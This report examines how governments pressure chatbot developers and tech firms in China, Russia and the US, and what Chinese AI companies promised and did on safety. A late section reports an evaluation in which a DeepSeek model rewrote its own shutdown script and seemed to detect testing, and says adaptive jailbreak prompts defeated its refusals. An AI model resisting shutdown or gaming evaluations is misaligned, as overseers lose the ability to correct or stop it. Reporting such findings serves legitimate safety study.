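Pan and Xu measured how these rules might affect models' answers. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events the government had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five foreign ones, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o were tested in 2025.

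| Model, questioned in Chinese | Refusals | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 10% | 8% |
| Foreign models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

DeepSeek refused far less often than Baichuan but gave many more completely inaccurate answers, so counting only refusals would understate how much it withheld. Some of these answers avoided the subject, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

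These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese developers might train on different data, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. If that were the cause, their models should do much better in English. Pan and Xu found that they did refuse less in English, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Weaker technology or more cautious customers could also explain the differences, but on 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models came much closer to the foreign ones.

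The timing also points to regulation. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the measures took effect, and it refused least of the four. But this is only one model, and its developers' academic background could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. Regulation is still the most likely main cause, because the models were most evasive on the subjects that the law requires developers to control.

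Vague rules also lead to mistakes no official would have wanted. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused to answer. They suggest a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The political part of the evaluation measured how often a model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, using 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

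The underlying percentages are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts DeepSeek V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. The evaluation also had a political purpose. It carried out a directive in President Trump's AI plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the institute was judging a foreign rival of American companies.

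Later results varied even more by language. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, answers from the model, built by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. NIST had expanded its list of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Neither NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a political result, so the official American figures for leading Chinese models are about a year old.

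### Training and filters

A developer can censor a chatbot by training the model to refuse or to give the official view, or by adding a filter, a separate program that reads the questions and answers and blocks some of them. Censorship from training remains in the model when someone downloads it, whereas a filter stays on the developer's service. The American institute ran its DeepSeek tests on downloaded models, so those results reflect only the training.

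In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the filters. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chat services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service, so they could see text that the service sent but did not leave on the screen.

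Out of 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Some filters stopped a question before it reached the model. Others acted after a web search or while the model was answering. When asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. In such cases the company's filter, rather than the model, blocked the answer.

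Filters that blocked questions were very consistent, but filters that blocked answers were erratic, because a model words its answer differently each time. The study counted only blocking by filters, and a model that has learned to avoid a subject gives a filter little to block, so Doubao's low count does not mean that it was the least censored of the five.

Developers use both training and filters because neither is sufficient. Users can often get around a model's trained refusals, and a developer that answers to a regulator wants a second barrier. The use of both methods may also explain why studies disagree about whether censorship varies by language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical censorship in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The American institute found large differences between languages,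 but it tested downloaded models without the filters that chatbot users also face.

Outsiders can remove some of the trained censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, which other developers had trained on the first one's output, said the evidence showed that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But outsiders don't always remove the censorship. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on a Qwen model, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

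Chinese censorship also affects models whose developers don't answer to a Chinese regulator. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in Nature that examined Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset and found that their influence may extend to American models. Nobody has shown that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. Some of the bias in Chinese models must also come from state media in training data, so comparing their scores with those of foreign models measures the effect of regulation better than the Chinese scores alone.

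### Russian models

The evidence on Russian models is much thinner. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an audit in which the non-profit Policy Genome put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. One of them, Yandex's assistant Alice, mostly refused to answer questions in English and tended to repeat the Kremlin's claims in Russian. When the auditors asked in English whether the killings in Bucha had been staged, Alice began with an accurate answer and then replaced it with a refusal, much as Qwen did when asked about China's leader.

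DeepSeek also endorsed Kremlin claims in several of its Russian answers, though its English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate. The Russian state has no regulatory power over DeepSeek's training, so the cause is more likely to be the Russian text it learned from, or China's own sympathy for Moscow. The same could be true of some of Alice's answers in Russian. Replacing an accurate answer that the model has already produced is stronger evidence of deliberate control. But seven questions are too few to establish how heavily Russian models are censored, or how they compare with Chinese ones.

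## When firms refused, left or could not comply

Some companies have refused demands from a state that could punish them at will, and a few refusals lasted for years. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010, and Telegram withheld its encryption keys through a two-year Russian block. Yahoo and Apple, however, complied with demands for users' data in China.

### Google and censored search in China

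Google opened Google.cn in January 2006 and agreed to leave out search results the Chinese government banned. It kept Gmail and its blogging service off Chinese servers, so the police could not get users' messages from its local staff.

In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers operating from China had broken into its network. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers apparently reached only two accounts and saw subject lines but not the emails themselves. On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site and its Chinese offices.

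Chinese officials told Google that self-censorship was not negotiable. On 22 March the company began redirecting visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, but kept researchers and salespeople on the mainland. Google stressed that executives in the United States had made every decision and that nobody should hold its Chinese employees responsible.

Google had little current revenue to lose in China. eWeek, a technology magazine, cites an analyst's estimate that China brought in $250–300 million in 2009, at most 1.3% of the company's revenue. Google's chief legal officer called the sum "truly immaterial", according to ClickZ's *What's at Stake With Google's Threat to Withdraw From China?* The potential future revenue was larger. Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010) estimated that Google would forgo revenue over about five years equal to 8.5–17% of its 2009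 worldwide revenue. Google's share of Chinese search traffic fell from 31% to under 20% during 2010, and in 2014 China blocked nearly all its remaining services.

Google made one concession. In June 2010, after officials threatened to revoke its operating licence, it replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) describes. The authorities renewed the licence in July. Users now needed an extra click, but Google still did not censor its results.

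### Dragonfly

By 2017 Google was secretly planning a return to China with Dragonfly, a search app that would hide results about democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. To build it, engineers took queries that Chinese users had typed into 265.com, a web directory Google owned. They checked which of Google's results for those queries the Chinese firewall blocked, and compiled a blacklist of thousands of sites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). No one has reported that Chinese officials threatened Google into building the app, but Google wanted to enter a market to which they controlled access.

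The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered that Google could serve "well over 99 percent" of Chinese queries, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018). In November a group of employees published a second letter. They wrote, in the text Gizmodo published, that many of them had joined Google partly because of its earlier stand on Chinese censorship. They also argued that Dragonfly would make it harder to refuse other governments, which is Schelling's point about concessions.

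An internal privacy rule did more immediate damage to the project than either letter. Google's privacy staff normally review any analysis of users' searches, but nobody had told them about the 265.com data. After learning of it from the press, they confronted the managers, and the engineers lost access to the data. The Intercept (2018) had already reported that, according to Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer who worked on Dragonfly, the head of Google's China business wanted the privacy review to be a formality.

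Google had planned to launch the Dragonfly app between January and April 2019. By December 2018 it had moved several groups of engineers to other work, and in July 2019 a vice-president told the US Senate that Google had "terminated" the project. TechSpot (2019) reports that employees had seen about 900 changes to the code after the project's supposed end, though Google dismissed this as speculation.

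Members of Congress also attacked Dragonfly, and Vice-President Mike Pence publicly called on Google to end it. It is impossible to say whether the employees would have won without this political support.

### The first Russian block of Telegram

In 2017 the FSB demanded the means to decrypt Telegram messages in a terrorism investigation. Telegram refused and was fined 800,000 roubles, about $14,000. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block the service.

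Durov, Telegram's founder, argued that the company could not comply. This was true of its "secret chats", which users have to choose and whose keys exist only on their own devices. Telegram stores ordinary chats on its servers and holds the keys, which it says it splits among several countries so that no single government can demand them. It could therefore probably have complied for most messages, but it refused.

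Telegram had no office in Russia, little revenue anywhere, and perhaps 10 to 15 million Russian users out of 200 million worldwide. Roskomnadzor tried to block the internet addresses of Telegram's servers, but Telegram rented servers from large cloud companies and kept moving to new addresses, while many users connected through intermediaries abroad. Roskomnadzor then blocked millions of addresses at a time, which cut off shops, banks and other businesses that used the same cloud companies.

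Telegram's Russian audience grew to about 30 million during the block, by Durov's count, and government bodies ran channels on Telegram. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to fight terrorism and extremism. No evidence has emerged that Telegram handed over its encryption keys, although outsiders cannot rule out a private understanding.

Telegram was less firm on other matters. In September 2021, the same weekend that Apple and Google removed the Smart Voting app, it suspended Navalny's Smart Voting bot. Durov cited Russia's ban on campaigning during elections. He had put himself beyond Russia's reach, but French police arrested him in August 2024 over crime on the platform. A month later, Telegram widened the range of cases in which it would give users' phone numbers and IP addresses to the authorities.

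### Slowdowns and a state-backed rival

Russia has since tried again, more gradually. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reports in *В Кремле рассказали о продолжающихся контактах с Telegram* that Roskomnadzor began restricting calls on Telegram in August 2025 and slowing the whole service in February 2026. A Moscow court also fined Telegram 10.8 million roubles ($140,000) that month for leaving banned content up (CPJ, 2026). The restrictions could disrupt far more people than in 2018, since Telegram had almost 96 million Russian users (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

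Roskomnadzor can now slow down a particular service with less damage to everyone else, because a 2019 law required internet providers to install equipment that recognises the service's traffic. The state can also offer a replacement, a messenger called Max that VK, the owner of VKontakte, launched in 2025. Since September of that year, sellers have had to install it on every new phone. Associated Press' *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026) notes that Max openly declares it will share users' data with the authorities on request.

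Telegram's daily audience in Russia fell by half between January and May 2026, according to BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026). Проскура (2026), in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, gives the research company Mediascope's figures for June:

| Messenger | Monthly users in Russia | Daily users in Russia |
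|---|---|---|
| Max | 86.2 million | 69.0 million |
| Telegram | 75.7 million | 35.4 million |
| WhatsApp | 63.5 million | 23.6 million |

Blocking Telegram was disruptive while millions of Russians and the government itself depended on it. Max, an alternative messaging app, makes blocking Telegram less disruptive, much as a second source of money made it easier for medieval kings to default on their debts.

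Telegram has not publicly given in. Казаков (2026), in *Контакты России с мессенджером Telegram продолжаются, заявили в Кремле*, quotes the Kremlin's spokesman on 27 July as saying that talks continued but Telegram was not very active in them. Two days later the FSB announced that it had charged Durov with aiding terrorism, which carries up to life in prison. It accused Telegram of leaving up channels that Ukrainian intelligence used to organise sabotage, and said 46 users of a dating bot, aged 12 to 22, had been detained since July 2025. Criminals and recruiters do use Telegram, as the French case also suggests, but a campaign aimed only at crime would not need to move the whole country to a messenger the authorities can read.

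The decline may not be permanent. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that the Russian audiences of WhatsApp and Telegram were growing again in October.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used a Yahoo account to send a website in New York his notes on a propaganda order. The order told his newspaper how to handle the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Investigators asked Yahoo's Beijing office about the account. Yahoo handed over his email and internet address, according to Democracy Now!'s *Yahoo Officials Defend Role in Chinese Journalist Jailing* (2007), and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

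In *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan* (Callahan, 2007), Yahoo's general counsel says that the Beijing office handled the demand alone and that he learned of it from the press in September 2005. The local employees could have gone to prison for refusing, and he told Congress that he could not ask them to risk their freedom. The state could therefore punish the people who decided whether to protect the user. At Google in 2010, by contrast, executives in California made the decision without telling their Chinese colleagues.

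Callahan had testified to Congress in 2006 that Yahoo knew nothing about the nature of the investigation, but the order had mentioned state secrets. He learned this eight months after testifying and did not correct his testimony. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2007) said that Yahoo had provided false information. Callahan replied that the phrase did not show that the case was political, because Chinese law on state secrets also covers military, economic and scientific matters. But a term that broad should have worried a company that promised its users privacy.

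Yahoo later faced a congressional hearing and a lawsuit in the United States over its compliance. At the hearing, its executives bowed in apology to Shi's mother. The lawsuit concerned Shi and Wang Xiaoning, a democracy activist who was also serving ten years, as MIT Technology Review's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Attacks Yahoo* (2007) reports. Yahoo settled it in the same month as the hearing. *Testimony of Jerry Yang* (2007) describes new human rights reviews for products and markets, and talks on an industry code. Those talks led to the Global Network Initiative in 2008. By then Yahoo no longer ran its Chinese business, which it had handed to Alibaba in 2005, and held about 40% of Alibaba.

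### Apple's Chinese data centre

Apple calls privacy a fundamental human right. Until 2018 it kept the encryption keys for Chinese customers' iCloud accounts in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted the backups, photos and documents in those accounts had to go through the American legal system.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, required companies to store customer data in the country. In February 2018 Apple transferred the iCloud accounts of mainland customers to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government, and moved their encryption keys to China too. Apple said it still controlled the keys and had built no back doors.

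The New York Times reported in 2021, based on internal documents and interviews, that Chinese state employees physically ran the computers and that Apple had given up the security hardware it used elsewhere because China would not approve it. The newspaper found no proof that the government had read the data. But it also reported, from Apple's own disclosures, that Apple had never given Chinese authorities the contents of an iCloud account before the law and had done so in nine cases in the three years afterwards.

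Apple had far more at stake than Google. Its sales in Greater China were $44.8 billion in its 2017 financial year, about a fifth of its total sales and some 150 times Google's Chinese revenue in 2009. Its suppliers also assembled most iPhones there, so Chinese officials could have disrupted iPhone sales worldwide. Apple kept its global privacy language and rewrote the terms for mainland customers to name the new partner. These customers could learn who stored their data, but they had much less protection than the global language suggests.

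### What the refusals had in common

The table rates each case on four conditions that might help a company refuse. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Case | Staff and assets out of reach | Small dependence on the market | Company lacks the data demanded | Staff or customers punish surrender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Partly | Yes | Not relevant to censorship | Somewhat | Refused; lost most of the market |
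| Google, Dragonfly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, staff | Abandoned its plan to comply |
| Telegram, 2018–2020 | Yes | Yes | Secret chats only | Yes, customers | Refused; state lifted the block |
| Telegram, 2025–2026 | Yes | Mostly | Secret chats only | Yes, customers | No public surrender; lost half its daily users |
| Yahoo, 2004 | No | Yes | No | Only later | Complied |
| Apple, 2018 | No | No | Partly, until the keys moved | Little | Complied |

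Google and Telegram could do without the market, and their decision-makers were out of the state's reach. Yahoo probably depended on China as little as Google did, yet it complied, so a small stake in the market was not enough by itself to make a firm refuse. Technical inability to comply was much less common. It protected Telegram's secret chats, but not the ordinary chats that most people use, and it had no bearing on Google's search results. Apple's experience suggests that a state can order a company to change a protective design.

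We cannot tell from these cases which condition caused the refusals. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and the table has six cases from four companies, all famous enough for journalists to investigate. The conditions may also have resulted from a decision to resist. Durov had no staff in Russia because he had already fallen out with the FSB, and Google kept Gmail off Chinese servers because it expected demands it would not want to meet. A company with the same arrangements but less determined leaders might have given way.

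### When the demand comes from the home government

An American frontier developer under pressure from Washington meets few of these conditions. Its founders, most of its researchers and many of its data centres are in the United States. It may be able to give up government contracts, but it can hardly give up its American customers, investors, chips and electricity. When Google left the Chinese search market, about 98% of its revenue came from elsewhere, whereas a developer that left the United States would be abandoning the base of its business.

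Technical inability to comply with government demands would do little to protect a developer's use restrictions. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour, so it cannot plausibly claim to be unable to remove a restriction. If the government runs a copy on its own machines, the developer may be unable to see what the model is doing or switch it off, and so unable to enforce its restrictions.

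Staff are an AI developer's best protection against state pressure. Leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work with a competitor, so a company that expects many of them to resign has good reason to refuse a government's demands. But Google's employees had the support of American politicians when they opposed Dragonfly. Employees who oppose their own government may find their colleagues divided, and some of the company's corporate customers will side with the government because they also sell to it.

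Moving abroad would be slow for a frontier AI developer, and perhaps impossible. Durov managed it by giving up VKontakte and starting again with a small team, and by his account Telegram still had only about 30 engineers in 2024. A frontier developer would have to move thousands of people and find new data centres. Its home government could use export controls to keep the model weights and chips in the country, or block a sale to a foreign buyer, much as China undid Meta's purchase of Manus. The new host country would also make demands of the developer.

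In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small American email service, to hand over encryption keys that would have exposed all its customers, because the FBI wanted to monitor one of them. The owner resisted, incurred fines of $5,000 a day, and finally surrendered the keys and, seeing no alternative, shut the service down the same day. An AI developer with billions of dollars in data centres and debts to repay could not easily shut down.

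A company can stay and fight an order at home if the courts work. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case six weeks later because it had found another way into the phone. No higher court ruled on the question. But Apple kept its policy even though its headquarters, executives and largest market were all within the US government's reach. Two years later, it moved its Chinese customers' encryption keys to Guizhou.

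## What Chinese AI firms promised on safety and ethics, and what they did

The Chinese government can punish the country's AI companies at will, and it is sometimes their biggest customer. Megvii and SenseTime, which both sold face recognition to the police, were in that position when they adopted codes of ethics in 2019 and 2020.

### Megvii, SenseTime and Uyghur recognition

Megvii issued its code in July 2019, a month before it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its six headings were legitimacy, human oversight, technical reliability and safety, fairness and diversity, accountability and prompt correction, and data security and privacy. SenseTime set up an ethics council in 2020 and adopted principles that AI should be people-centred, controllable and sustainable. Neither company's principles ruled out sales to the police, but a promise of fairness is hard to reconcile with software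 that sorts people by ethnicity.

The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police across China were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang. It named Megvii and SenseTime among the companies behind the software. SenseTime replied that its teams did not know of any such use. Megvii said it was concerned with the safety of individuals, not with monitoring groups.

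In December 2020 The Washington Post and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, described a January 2018 Huawei report that Megvii's software, running on Huawei's equipment, had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test, and Megvii said its systems were not designed to label ethnic groups. A month later IPVM found that Megvii and SenseTime had mentioned Uyghurs in patent applications from 2019. Megvii promised to withdraw its application, said it had never developed ethnic labelling, and admitted that it had lacked proper control over its marketing and sales materials. SenseTime called its own wording regrettable and pointed out that the application predated its ethics code. In December 2021 the US Treasury said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software that could identify Uyghurs, but SenseTime denied this.

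This evidence shows what the companies could build or planned to build more clearly than it shows whether they broke their ethics codes. The Huawei test took place 18 months before Megvii issued its ethics code, and the patent applications date from a year when Megvii had only just issued its code and SenseTime did not yet have one. Some early reports were also overstated. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that a police app in Xinjiang contained Megvii software, then issued a correction because the software was inactive. SenseTime had sold its stake in a Xinjiang surveillance venture the month before. But neither company let outsiders examine its police contracts after adopting its ethics code, so nobody can confirm that the codes changed anything.

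No Chinese official is known to have ordered either company to set aside its code. Officials had little need to, since the codes did not stop the police from buying from the companies. The strongest known pressure came from the US government, which put both companies on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, and the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps to run. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

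The original text had six clauses. CAICT presented a revised version with seven on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The security news site Secrss (2025) reproduces it in full. A company that accepts the revised text promises:

1. to put someone in charge of safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines and manage risk throughout a model's life, including when it releases a model openly;
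2. to have experts try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it;
3. to protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks;
4. to test its infrastructure with simulated attacks and prepare for emergencies;
5. to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry;
6. to research frontier safety, and to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk fields;
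7. to take part in international discussions on AI safety and help people learn to use AI.

None of these clauses obliges a company to withhold a dangerous model, as the strongest of the Seoul commitments did. Each company also chooses its own baselines. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that researches, tests and advises on AI safety, compares the two versions. The first five clauses did not change, and the seventh was new. The later version added the sixth clause's wording on misuse and removed its references to AI agents and robots. The sixth clause does not define the frontier risks it covers.

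Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT, a state think tank, followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

The results appeared in July 2025 on a new website, which summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found the practices fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company. The site also listed five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo.

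### A dispute over compliance

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), co-written by Singer, argued that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of Chinese commitments. A commenter called the article highly misleading, saying that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first round.

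Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul AI safety commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never did. In late 2025, METR found no safety framework from any of the three signatories, and Z.ai still had none in June 2026.

The claim about DeepSeek is weaker. The revised text names no signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it is not significant. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which would still include DeepSeek. The text contains seven promises, while the plans for future work are in CAICT's announcement, where the think tank said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Companies did report practices, but the 43 are pooled in one list that does not show what DeepSeek did.

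China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had a result by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

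These figures do not prove that the companies broke the second clause, which requires them to test models but not to publish the results. Many of the 857 models also predate the commitments. DIGITIMES cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek was doing at least some of what it had promised, but outsiders could not tell how well.

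### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI developers twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

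| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
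| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The institute had found no published framework from any of the three Chinese companies. They did better on current harms, a category that includes standard safety test results, privacy and past incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in that category. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, unlike Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, and the reviewers considered it more open than its Chinese peers.

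The index relies mainly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. This matters especially for China, where companies may report privately to officials. To reduce the bias, the institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The grades still measure what companies have shown better than they measure how safe the models are.

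### Testing the models themselves

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests models directly, so it depends less on what companies disclose. It combines a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards into a risk index. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest recorded index rose in one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. For models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family, risk spiked early and then fell.

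Chinese firms' safety record became more mixed in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). In May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Chinese companies also took some precautions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance set up a safety department.

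DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI to examine one of its models. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared in late November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested it with and without guardrails, the extra protections that DeepSeek can run on its own service.

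In all five areas tested, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest closed and open models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. Its safeguards were weak against attackers who adapted their prompts to get around its refusals, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under these attacks. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but the downloadable model does not include them.

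The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urged caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Other testers had seen similar behaviour. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software intended to shut it down.

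The company had not answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire that spring, so commissioning a critical evaluation and letting the evaluator publish it was a large step.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, about a week after that evaluation, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model, one risk area at a time, with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

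| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Proof of a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

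DeepSeek's policy is to test every model without guardrails before releasing its weights, and to approve online service and downloads separately. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. This promise is close to the central Seoul commitment, though DeepSeek never signed the Seoul text. It is narrower because it covers only release, while the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

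One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what competitors have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 70 on cyberattacks and the leading closed model scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 80, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. This makes some sense, since criminals could download the rival's model instead. But if every developer followed the same rule, one careless release would relax the procedure for all the others.

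DeepSeek's red lines could limit that drift, but the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Liu adds that the ethics committee consists of DeepSeek's management and staff from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. Nobody yet knows whether the committee would stop a release that DeepSeek's founder wanted.

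The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. The framework's first version came out in July 2025, at the same event as CAICT's revised commitments, and is far more specific than those commitments. It covers seven dangers, including self-replication, deception by models and collusion between models. For each danger, it defines a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and a "red line", which no model should cross. Developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment if a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line. The laboratory and its partners applied the framework to 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line.

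So Chinese institutions could publish red lines in 2025 without any known penalty, even though the companies' own commitments contained no red lines. The laboratory gave up little by defining red lines for other people's models, but a company that adopts them may have to withhold a product. Concordia AI helped write the framework, was paid by DeepSeek to test a model, and now has its red lines in DeepSeek's policy. Its critical findings suggest that it kept its independence despite these ties, but the findings would be more convincing with a second evaluator.

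### State pressure, scarce resources or little demand?

The Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade to one company each from China, the United States and Europe, so companies can fail without being under authoritarian rule. But the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, about half the 1.54 average of the six Western companies, and all three scored below Meta. Something about their situation may have lowered their scores, though three companies are too few to be sure.

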